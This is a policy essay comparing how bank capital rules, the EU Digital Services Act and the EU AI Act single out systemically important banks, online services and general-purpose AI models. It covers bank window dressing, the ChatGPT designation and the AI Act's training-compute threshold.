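The best argument for discretion is that indicators miss things. A formula that uses last year's balance sheets will not reflect this year's merger. Supervisors may also need judgment to list a company that dominates a single service, because the cap on substitutability limits how much that dominance can add to its score. Non-bank companies are harder to compare with one another than banks are. An insurer and an asset manager can threaten the financial system for different reasons, so a single set of weights may suit neither.

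In *Comment to FSOC*, Public Citizen, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club, which support a strong Council, object that the 2026 proposal's conditions on its discretion would make it harder to designate companies that endanger financial stability. They particularly object to requiring the Council to estimate the likelihood of distress, because a company can look safe until shortly before it fails.

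However, a broad power invites lobbying. The Joint Trades Coalition (2026), a group of industry associations, commented on the proposal in May 2026 and cited a letter it had sent the Treasury Secretary in July 2025, eight months before the proposal came out. This does not prove that the associations influenced the text, but companies have good reason to keep lobbying when an authority can rewrite the test without new legislation. Banks lobby over the Basel formula too, but a change in the formula affects every bank, and outsiders can use the published data to calculate who gains.

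Discretion also makes the law less predictable than a published formula would. An insurer that wanted to avoid designation in 2018, 2020 and 2024 would have had to satisfy three different versions of the Council's guidance, even if its business had not changed.

Judge Collyer ruled against the Council because it had ignored its own guidance, estimated no losses and left out costs. The Council could have avoided all three mistakes, and she did not rule that regulators must use a formula, so the risk of legal challenge is a less decisive objection to using judgment than it may seem. Still, an authority that relies on judgment has to build a new case for each company, and the company can attack any weak step in it. With a score, most of the argument takes place once, when the authority chooses the indicators and weights.

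Regulators seem to need some power to override the indicators for AI agents, because a developer can give an agent access to a payment system in an afternoon, while the latest usage figures still cover the previous quarter. They could limit that power by adapting the Basel process. They would calculate the result from the indicators first, allow departures only if they change an agent's duties, and require the strongest evidence from whoever has the most to gain. It would be better if they also published their reasons for each departure, which the Financial Stability Board's 2025 notice does not give.

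## Has the scoring of banks worked?

The banks on the G-SIB list hold more capital than they did before the 2008 crisis, and their share of global banking has shrunk since the Basel Committee began to score them. How far the scoring caused either change is much less certain. Some banks also make themselves look smaller on the date used for scoring, and the bank failures of 2023 showed that a bank can cause alarm throughout the banking system even if its score is far below the cut-off for the list.

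### Did the designated banks become safer?

The main evaluation, FSB (2021), examined a decade of reforms meant to end "too big to fail". It concluded that the reforms had reduced systemic risk and moral hazard (the temptation to take more risk because someone else will pay for the losses) without material side effects, although some gaps remained.

This is only weak evidence that the score works. The FSB evaluated a package of extra capital and loss-absorbing debt, closer supervision, and new powers to wind up failed banks. The score helps decide which banks face the strictest version of that package, so an improvement in those banks' health could come from any part of it.

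The evidence was also indirect. Few banks had gone through the new winding-up procedures by 2021, so the FSB had to infer from market behaviour whether investors expected to bear losses if a large bank failed. Those expectations can be wrong, and most of the analysis covered the calm years before the pandemic.

In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, the economist Hellwig (2021) criticized the consultation draft of the FSB's evaluation for treating capital mainly as a way to avoid bankruptcy and discourage gambling. Hellwig argues that ample capital also protects the rest of the system while a bank is still operating, because a bank that can absorb a loss has less need to sell assets or cut lending afterwards. If so, the FSB may have undervalued extra capital.

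The Basel Committee's study of the first decade of scores found that G-SIBs' role had shrunk in every category of systemic importance (Jones, 2024, *Global banking watchdog cracks down on big lenders gaming capital rules*). The Committee thought the banks "appear to have adjusted their balance sheets" in response to the rules, as it had hoped. But scores are shares, so a bank's score also falls when other banks grow faster.

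The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the American version of the rules, compares two scores for the eight US G-SIBs. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, their combined score fell by 3% on the Basel method but rose by 18% on a second American method, which mostly uses dollar amounts instead of shares of the total. The banks were doing considerably more business but had become slightly less important relative to their competitors.

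A 2021 study by Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, cited by the Federal Reserve, estimated that the surcharges reduced G-SIBs' lending to American companies. Whether that is harmful depends on what the borrowers did next. If they went to smaller banks, the surcharge moved business away from the most important banks, which is part of its purpose.

### Shrinking for the photograph

For most indicators, a bank reports the amount it holds on the last day of its financial year. This gives it a reason to shrink in December and grow again in January, a practice known as window dressing. Derivatives are especially easy to shrink, because two banks can cancel contracts that offset each other and reduce the face value of their holdings with little effect on their risk.

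A year-end dip does not prove that a bank is managing its score, since business may slow over the holidays anyway. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) addressed this in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* by applying a method called difference-in-differences to detailed data from individual banks. The method compares the change at banks that have an incentive to manage their scores with the change at banks that do not. If, for example, derivatives fell by 8% in the first group and 4% in the second, the method would attribute 4 percentage points of the first group's fall to the incentive.

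Those figures are invented, but the researchers do attribute about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives to the G-SIB rules. That amounts to 3% to 5% of all such derivatives worldwide each year.

Other studies point the same way:

- At the European Central Bank, Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow found that G-SIBs reduced several activities at year-end, with larger reductions at banks that had stronger incentives.
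- A 2021 paper from the Bank for International Settlements estimated that up to 13 banks in the EU would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements without window dressing, according to Jones.
- Berry, Khan and Rezende, in a 2020 Federal Reserve staff note, found that US G-SIBs cut their derivatives at year-end by more than other US banks did.

Three financial industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Basel Committee that its case lacked robust evidence of window dressing. The objection has some force against studies that only document a dip, but it is weaker against a comparison between banks with different incentives. Several teams using different data have now found the same pattern.

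The effect on any one score is small. Suppose a bank has 4% of the sample's derivatives, which gives it 400 points on that indicator. The indicator has a weight of one fifteenth, so it adds about 27 points to the overall score. If the bank cuts its derivatives by 10% in December, it saves fewer than 3 points. The Federal Reserve's estimate for all the affected indicators is similar: using averages over the year would raise US G-SIBs' scores on the Basel method by 2% to 3%. (This may be too low, because the Federal Reserve worked from quarterly data, which can miss dips that recur at the end of every quarter.)

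Lowering its score by three points helps a bank only if it is just above a bucket boundary, where the reduction can cut its capital requirement by half a percentage point. Banks seem to understand this well, since the Federal Reserve has observed that scores under the second American method tend to cluster just below the top of a bucket, especially at year-end.

Window dressing also affects other people, because large banks are major lenders in the market for repos (short-term loans secured by bonds or similar assets). A 2024 study by Bassi, Behn, Grill and Waibel found that the surcharges lead G-SIBs to cut back sharply on repos at year-end. This can disturb prices and trading volumes for a few days, even though the surcharges are meant to make the financial system more stable.

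### The proposal to use averages

The obvious remedy is to have banks report averages over the year instead of figures from one day, and the Basel Committee (2024) proposed this for most indicators in March of that year. A bank that shrank by 10% for the last week of December would then lower its annual average by only about 0.2%. The Committee suggested starting in January 2027, according to BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024).

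The proposal to replace year-end figures with averages has moved slowly. The Basel Committee (2025) still used year-end figures for that year's scores, and the Federal Reserve's March 2026 notice still described averaging as something the Committee had consulted on.

Under the Federal Reserve's own plans, US G-SIBs would report daily averages for items they can change quickly, such as derivatives and loans to other financial institutions. They would report monthly averages for items that are slow to change or laborious to count, such as assets with no market price. Payments and underwriting need no change because banks already report a total for the whole year. Regulators of AI agents could avoid the problem from the start by measuring use over a period rather than on a date that developers know in advance.

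### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Signature Bank also failed. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the US authorities declared a systemic risk and protected all depositors at both banks.

The bank was far from qualifying for the G-SIB list. Its share of the sample's total exposures would have reached even 1.3% only if that total were about $16 trillion or less, and the four largest Chinese banks alone exceeded that.

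The alarm spread mainly because other banks resembled Silicon Valley Bank. It had large losses on long-term bonds, whose value had fallen as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance. Depositors elsewhere could see that their own banks had similar weaknesses. The Basel score counts what financial institutions owe one another, but two banks can be exposed to the same shock without owing each other anything. Changing the weights would not close this gap, because none of the 13 indicators measures how similar banks are.

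However, the episode does not show that Silicon Valley Bank was as important as a G-SIB. The authorities intervened before anyone could see how much damage the failure would do, and officials with one weekend to decide are likely to err on the side of a rescue.

The G-SIB surcharge alone would not have saved the bank either. The lowest surcharge, 1% of risk-weighted assets (assets counted in proportion to their riskiness), would have required about $1.1 billion in extra capital. The bank had about $15 billion in losses on bonds that its accounts did not recognize because it planned to hold them to maturity. The stricter liquidity rules and closer supervision that apply to the largest US banks might have helped more.

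A US asset threshold may have mattered more than the Basel cut-off. Until 2018, stricter federal standards applied to US bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets. According to the Federal Reserve, Congress then raised that threshold to $250 billion but let the regulator apply stricter standards to groups with at least $100 billion in certain circumstances. Silicon Valley Bank was between those two levels, so the strictness of its requirements depended largely on regulators' choices.

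### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had been on the G-SIB list since 2011 and was in the first bucket in the last quarter of 2022, when customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take the bank over, with emergency loans from the central bank and a state guarantee against some of the losses.

The Credit Suisse case counts in favour of the score, which is meant to identify banks whose failure would endanger others, not to predict which banks will fail. The Basel Committee had identified Credit Suisse as such a bank, and the Swiss authorities treated it as one.

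The case reflects worse on the duties that come with designation. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements, including the surcharge, until the end, but capital does not stop depositors from leaving a bank they no longer trust. Switzerland also had a plan for winding up the bank but chose a takeover instead. The FSB concluded later in 2023 that the plan could have worked, but the authorities' decision not to use it weakens the earlier claim that the reforms had made it possible to wind up large banks.

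To validate a measure of impact, researchers would need to compare the damage done when banks with different scores fail. Governments step in to prevent that damage whenever they fear it will be large, so the data for this comparison may never exist.

### The second American score

The United States uses the Basel score, which it calls method 1, to decide which of its banks are G-SIBs. Each of those banks then calculates a second score, method 2, and must meet whichever capital surcharge is higher. Silicon Valley Bank would not have had a method 2 score because it was not a G-SIB.

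Method 2 leaves out substitutability and adds short-term wholesale funding, meaning short-term borrowing from other institutions and large depositors. It multiplies most of the bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients:

score = (coefficient 1 × amount 1) + (coefficient 2 × amount 2) + … + 350 × (short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets)

The Federal Reserve based the coefficients on global totals from 2012 and 2013 and has not changed them since. A bank's score therefore depends only on its own business, which makes planning easier. Unlike a Basel score, the score also rises if all banks grow together.

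The drawback is that scores rise with inflation and economic growth. Take an invented bank with a method 2 score of 500, of which 150 comes from short-term funding. Suppose that prices and every bank's balance sheet grow by 20%:

| | Before | After 20% growth everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Points from fixed coefficients | 350 | 420 |
| Points from short-term funding (a ratio) | 150 | 150 |
| **Method 2 score** | **500** | **570** |
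| **Method 2 surcharge** | **2.5%** | **3.0%** |

A bank's surcharge can rise even when its place in the economy has not changed. Method 2 surcharges are now, on average, about twice as high as method 1 surcharges, and method 2 sets the requirement for all eight US G-SIBs.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to divide the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for growth in the US economy, including inflation. It chose 1.2 because method 2 scores had outgrown method 1 scores by about 20 percentage points since 2019. It also estimated the effect of three other ways to adjust the coefficients, with the rest of the proposal unchanged:

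| Basis for adjusting the coefficients | Average surcharge (percentage points) | Total capital required by surcharges |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | −0.4 | −10% |
| Consumer prices since 2015 | −0.6 | −18% |
| The latest global bank totals | −0.3 | −2.4% |
| Growth of large US banks that are not G-SIBs | −0.7 | −22% |

Each of the four comparisons is a defensible way to measure a bank's size, yet the largest reduction in capital is about nine times the smallest. Adjusting for the size of the economy seems best in the long run, because a bank failure would damage the economy. If banks grew faster than the economy, their scores would still rise.

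The banking industry wants a larger adjustment. The trade groups BPI and Financial Services Forum (2026) complain that the coefficients ignore more than a decade of economic growth. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Financial Services Forum, 2026) suggests adjusting for the full 91% growth in nominal activity since 2012, which would cut the coefficients by almost half. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposes any reduction and argues that G-SIBs need more capital than they have now.

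The Federal Reserve would also change how the formula treats short-term funding. The formula currently divides this funding by risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower its score by taking on riskier assets. A bank with $200 billion of short-term funding and $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets scores 70 points for funding, but only 50 if its risk-weighted assets rise to $1.4 trillion. The Federal Reserve would count only the amount of funding and reduce its weight in the total score from about 30% to 20%.

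*Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JP Morgan and Bank of America raised concerns about that change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The Federal Reserve expects banks with relatively few risk-weighted assets to gain most from it.

The Federal Reserve would also replace method 2's 100-point buckets with 20-point ones. If a bank's score rose from 329 to 330, its surcharge would rise by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so the bank would gain less from slightly lowering its score in December. Method 1 would keep its wide buckets to stay consistent with other countries.

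The changes are not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to complete them shortly, but she gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). A day later, Walker reported that the gap between American and Basel surcharges was the largest on record (*US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, 2026).

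## How does the Digital Services Act single out very large services?

The Basel score combines 13 figures, but designation under the DSA depends on one, the number of people in the EU who use a service in an average month. The European Commission must designate any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million such users. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, has rejected challenges to the rule from Zalando and Amazon. But the Commission took more than ten months to apply the rule to ChatGPT, because it first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was.

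### One number

The user cut-off in Article 33 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is about a tenth of the EU's population. If the population grows or shrinks by at least 5%, the Commission has to adjust the cut-off to keep it at a tenth. Unlike a bank's score, whether a service reaches the cut-off therefore does not depend on its competitors. If every platform doubled its users, more platforms would reach it.

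The Commission designates services by user numbers alone. It does not consider how a service earns money, how much harm it has caused or how well it polices itself. Wikipedia, a non-profit encyclopedia, is therefore on the same list as TikTok. The list has a single tier, which includes both Roblox, a gaming platform that reported roughly 48 million monthly users, and ChatGPT's search function, which reported 159 million, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

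Only online platforms and online search engines can be designated as very large. An online platform stores information that its users provide and makes it available to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. After the designations of August 2026, the list had 28 services, according to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Who counts as a user

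The Act calls a user an "active recipient". On a platform, this is anyone who posts something or sees what others have posted. On a search engine, it is anyone who enters a query and sees results. A user doesn't need an account, and one visit in a month is enough to count.

Under Recital 77, companies should avoid counting the same person twice where they can. They may also leave out bots and scrapers (programs that copy web pages) if they can do so without extra tracking. That exception could become important as people send AI agents to websites. If a thousand people use agents to compare prices on a marketplace, the marketplace might count a thousand visitors or none, even though all of them rely on what it displays.

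At least every six months, companies must count their own users and publish the monthly average for the previous six months. The Commission can also use other information if it doubts a company's figure. The average is harder to window-dress than banks' year-end figures.

The Commission can prescribe a method for counting users but had not done so by September 2025. Companies therefore count in different ways, and their figures are not necessarily comparable, as the law firm A&L Goodbody pointed out in *Zalando v Commission* (2025). The Commission did use a common method to calculate the fees that designated companies pay for their supervision. TikTok challenged its fee decision, and the General Court annulled it in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) because the Commission should have laid down the method in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament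 and the Council can block.

A service leaves the list only after an uninterrupted year below 45 million users. Stripchat, an adult video site, left the list in 2025. The waiting period keeps services near the threshold from moving on and off the list with every new user count.

### Zalando and the uncounted users

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell on its site through its Partner Programme. It counts as an online platform only because of the Partner Programme, where it publishes information that comes from others. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users when it designated Zalando in April 2023. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, a figure it calculated from the value of its partners' sales.

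The General Court rejected that argument in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). Someone who looks at a partner's jacket and buys nothing has still seen the partner's information, so sales are the wrong measure. For some products, Zalando and its partners also shared a single page with the same pictures and text, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Since Zalando could not tell which users had seen partners' information, the Commission was entitled to count all users.

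Zalando was free to produce a lower figure by a reliable method, as A&L Goodbody notes, but it had no such method. In practice, a company that mixes a covered function with an uncovered one needs records that separate the users of each, or all of them may be counted. A developer that puts search, conversation and agents behind a single text box could easily have this problem.

Zalando also argued that the rules for counting users were too vague to be lawful. The General Court disagreed and left each company responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not underestimate its number of users. Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice in November 2025. It argues, among other grounds, that the General Court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

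### Amazon and the risk of a large shop

Amazon accepted the Commission's user count but challenged the threshold itself. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), it argued before the General Court of the European Union that marketplaces do not create systemic risk. The company said that banks form a system because they depend on one another, whereas trouble at one online shop does not spread to the next.

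The Court replied that the DSA covers risks to society as a whole, whether or not the platforms are connected. This partly answers the critics who ask what the "system" in the DSA is. A marketplace can create a systemic risk simply by showing dangerous products to a large part of the population.

Amazon also claimed that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces, because large ones protect their reputations. The Court did not decide whether this was true. It reasoned that even if Amazon's checks had worked so far, its store could expose many people to illegal content in future as long as it kept its 45 million users. The Basel Committee's rules likewise do not exempt a bank from designation because it is prudent.

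Another objection was that the threshold misses platforms that dominate a single country. A social network used by every adult in the Netherlands would have far fewer than 45 million users, even if it could sway a Dutch election. The Court answered that such platforms are less likely to create risks at EU level, which is true but doesn't address the risk to the country where the platform is dominant.

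Finally, Amazon argued that legislators could have used qualitative criteria or a presumption that companies could rebut. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the law, but thought a case-by-case approach would create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and expense, and the Court accepted them as a reason to prefer the user count.

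The ruling establishes that the threshold is lawful but not that it is well chosen, because EU judges give legislators wide discretion in this field and strike down only measures that are "manifestly inappropriate". Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to The Star's *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025).

### ChatGPT crosses the line

OpenAI publishes a user figure only for ChatGPT search, which looks things up on the web. Its first figures, 11.2 million and then 41.3 million, were below the threshold, as Search Engine Land reported. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is more than four times the threshold.

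| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The figure of 120.4 million, the first above the threshold, was online by 21 October 2025, the date of a social media post that Travel Tomorrow reproduces. *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* (Stieffatre) gives 22 October as the publication date. The Commission replied that it was assessing the information. It was still doing so when OpenAI published the next figure on 27 April 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

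The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, 314 days after the October 2025 post. Amazon's designation came 67 days after its user figure was published. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The real delay is probably longer. ChatGPT search averaged 41.3 million users over the six months to March 2025 and was growing fast, so its monthly total had probably passed 45 million before that period ended. If so, the duties will start nearly two years after it crossed the threshold. Averaging and half-yearly publication account for about seven months of this. They suit a service that grows slowly, but AI products can multiply their users within a single reporting period.

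### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The Commission had to work out whether ChatGPT belonged to a category that legislators had written before it existed, though its number of users was never in doubt. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that large language models needed analysis "case-by-case", GDN Online reported. Politics may also have slowed the decision, since the US government strongly opposes applying the DSA to American companies, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

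Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Much of this definition fits ChatGPT search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall arguing in 2023 that web access would bring ChatGPT within the definition. They add that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) makes a similar case on the ground that results in "any format" need not be a list of links.

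It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an "intermediary", because intermediaries carry or store other people's information, while ChatGPT writes its own answers. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* quotes Joan Barata, a law professor, who doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the Act's three main types of intermediary. The Verfassungsblog article argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback. This argument is weak, because a host stores what its users ask it to store. Saved conversations would fit that description better than feedback does.

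The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts and queries, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). ChatGPT fits the platform category less well, because platforms spread information to the public and most of its conversations are private.

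Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, sees another reason to avoid the platform label. The law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the label would have implied that a model's output is someone else's material. This argument may overstate what OpenAI stood to gain, because the protection covers only information that users provide. OpenAI would still have had to persuade a court that ChatGPT's answers come from its users.

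### Does the designation cover conversation?

Many people use ChatGPT for things other than search. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine*, describes using it every day to think, write and analyse, but never to search. The figure of 159.1 million that the Commission relied on does not include such users.

It is disputed whether the extra duties reach these uses. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes the designation as too narrow to cover most conversations. If a user asks who is standing in a local election, the DSA should apply to the answer. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, the DSA may not apply, although misinformation could do more damage there.

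Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision more broadly. They note that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one. But they also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, a precedent that seems to favour the narrow reading.

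The broad reading is more practical. A user can move from search to conversation within one exchange, often without noticing, and OpenAI can hardly assess how ChatGPT influences elections if it must ignore everything after the first answer. The Commission has not yet tested this argument in enforcement, and the courts have not ruled on it.

Agent functions fit the search engine category even less well. If someone asks ChatGPT to find and book a cheap flight, finding the flight is a search but paying for it is not, because the definition ends with returning results. If the agent buys the wrong ticket or gives card details to a fraudulent site, the harm comes from an action that search engines do not take. The "related systems" argument might bring such actions within the risk assessment. However, if the same agent were sold separately without a search function, it might be neither a search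 engine nor a platform, and then it could not be designated however many users it had.

### The gatekeeper test

Amazon's preferred alternative came from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law meant to keep digital markets open to competition. The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. To qualify under Article 3, a company must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and hold a position that is entrenched or likely to become so.

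These conditions are qualitative, but numbers create a presumption that a company meets them:

| | Very large service (DSA) | Gatekeeper (DMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the EU | 45 million a month | 45 million a month, plus 10,000 business users a year |
| Size of company | Not considered | €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year |
| Period for user numbers | Six-month average | Each of the last three financial years |
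| Can a company above the thresholds avoid designation? | No | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| Can the Commission designate a company below them? | No | Yes, after a market investigation |

A company must also provide the same service in at least three member states for the presumption to apply. To rebut the presumption, the company must show that it does not satisfy the underlying conditions even though it meets the thresholds. The Commission can also designate a company that misses a threshold, after considering factors such as network effects, access to data and how hard it is for users to switch.

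Companies and the Commission have used both routes. Microsoft's Bing is a very large search engine under the DSA. It also met the DMA's thresholds, but in February 2024 the Commission accepted that it was not an important gateway. Two months later, the Commission designated iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, even though iPadOS did not meet the thresholds. A user count alone would have given the wrong result in both cases, at least by the DMA's own standards.

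This precision took time, but not as much as one might expect. The investigation of Bing lasted about five months and that of iPadOS about eight, while ChatGPT waited ten months under the supposedly faster DSA. (The comparison slightly flatters the DMA, because the companies had sent in their figures about two months before the investigations began.)

ChatGPT could eventually face the gatekeeper test too. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the DMA lists search engines among the services it covers, but not generative AI. Even if 2025 counts as the first year above 45 million users, ChatGPT search could not complete three qualifying years before the end of 2027. To designate it sooner, the Commission would have to use the qualitative route.

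### Speed, certainty and reach

A numerical threshold makes designation quick and certain when everyone agrees on what is being counted. Amazon disputed almost everything about its designation, but it accepted that it had crossed the threshold.

The ChatGPT case narrows this argument without refuting it. A user threshold means the regulator does not have to judge how important a service is, but it must still decide what kind of service it is, which is harder with new technology. Legislators who wanted a clear threshold for AI agents would first need to define agents in a way that does not depend on whether they resemble search engines.

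The more serious objection is that the number of users is a poor measure of risk when the harm falls on people who do not use the service. It is a reasonable measure for content that harms those who see it, because it limits how many people the service can harm directly. The messaging app Telegram reported 41 million EU users in February 2024, which kept it below the threshold, but a criminal group that organizes on such an app can harm people who have never installed it.

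Agents widen this gap between the number of users and the possible harm. A shopping assistant with 50 million users might do little harm beyond recommending the wrong product. An agent that runs payments for a few large banks might have only several hundred users, all bank employees, but a mistake could affect millions of customers.

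## How does the AI Act decide that a model carries systemic risk?

Of the three regimes, only the AI Act has criteria for how independently a system acts. Before the European Commission designates a general-purpose AI model as carrying systemic risk, it must consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, as well as its size and number of users. In practice, the computation used in training has mattered more than all of these. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities without any decision by the Commission.

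### Two routes in Article 51

Article 51 sets out two ways a model can be classified as carrying systemic risk, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by technical tools such as benchmarks. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a).

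Only point (b) works like the designation of a bank or platform, which has no extra duties until an authority names it. A model that meets point (a) enters the category immediately, even if the Commission does not know it exists.

Hacker and colleagues argue that, despite the wording of point (a), high-impact capabilities are not enough, and the model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, all of the most advanced models would qualify, including any that could not do systemic harm. Their reading fits Article 52, which lets a provider argue that a highly capable model presents no such risk.

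### Counting computation

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it does not name a test for them. The presumption fills this gap with a number that a developer can estimate before training starts. For a standard language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the internal values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

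Under Recital 111, the developer must also count the compute used for fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. If this work adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the developer's initial 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. This matters for agents because developers teach models to use tools and carry out long tasks largely in the later stages of training.

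Computation after deployment does not count toward the total, which is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model for a minute or ten thousand copies for a week. The presumption therefore does not depend on how many agents are running or how long they work alone.

Hacker and colleagues warn that a compute threshold can miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure and include large models that few people depend on. They add that more efficient training and advances in reinforcement learning (training by reward) cast doubt on the threshold before the rules were fully in place.

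The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and under Recital 111 it should do so as algorithms and hardware improve. Whether to raise or lower it is not obvious. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper hardware lets more developers cross 10^25, which is a reason to raise it if the category is to stay small.

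### Notice and rebuttal

Article 52, in the version the European Commission publishes, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition in point (a) or "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that books enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows before training begins that the model will meet the condition, so the Commission could receive notice before the model exists. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the Commission could not designate ChatGPT until the service had gained tens of millions of users.

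This arrangement relies on companies to count honestly, which is its weakness. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures for computation. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified, it may designate the model itself. An insider could report such a model through the whistleblower tool that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, now has (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

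A provider that wants to avoid classification must send its arguments with the notice. The burden is on the provider to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the model stays in the category.

Rebuttal is even harder when a provider gives notice before or during training, because it can hardly prove that the model's safeguards work without a finished model to test. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

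If the Commission has designated a model by decision, its provider can request a reassessment after six months, giving objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 contains no such procedure for a model classified as carrying systemic risk because of its capabilities.

### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

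When the Commission designates a model by decision, it must consider seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists in full. The two in bold matter most for AI agents.

| Point | Criterion |
|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens |
| (c) | Computation used for training, in FLOP or estimated from cost, time or energy |
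| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each |
| **(e)** | **Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to** |
| **(f)** | **High impact on the internal market due to reach, which the law presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU** |
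| (g) | Number of registered end-users |

Points (a), (b) and (c) of Annex XIII overlap heavily, because the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens largely determines the computation. They also help little in the cases where the Commission needs the annex. The presumption already covers models above 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission will mostly use the annex for models below that threshold, which will tend to look unremarkable on all three measures. The case for designating them has to come from the other four criteria.

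Point (e) comes closest to a legal test of agency because it refers directly to autonomy. It also covers the number of tasks a model can do, which resembles what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call generality, and access to tools, which partly covers efficacy. It does not mention goal complexity. The Commission writes in its published answers on the Act that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating a model. This is the Commission's view, not a rule, and neither the annex nor the answers specify how much autonomy is enough.

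The presumption in point (f) is narrower than the compute presumption. A model available to 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market, but the Commission must still weigh the other criteria before deciding whether the model carries systemic risk.

The wording is also unclear about who counts as a business user. Suppose a software company builds an invoicing agent on someone else's model and sells it to 12,000 European businesses. If those businesses count as users of the model, the presumption applies, but if only the software company counts, the model has one business user. An open model that anyone can download without registering might have none.

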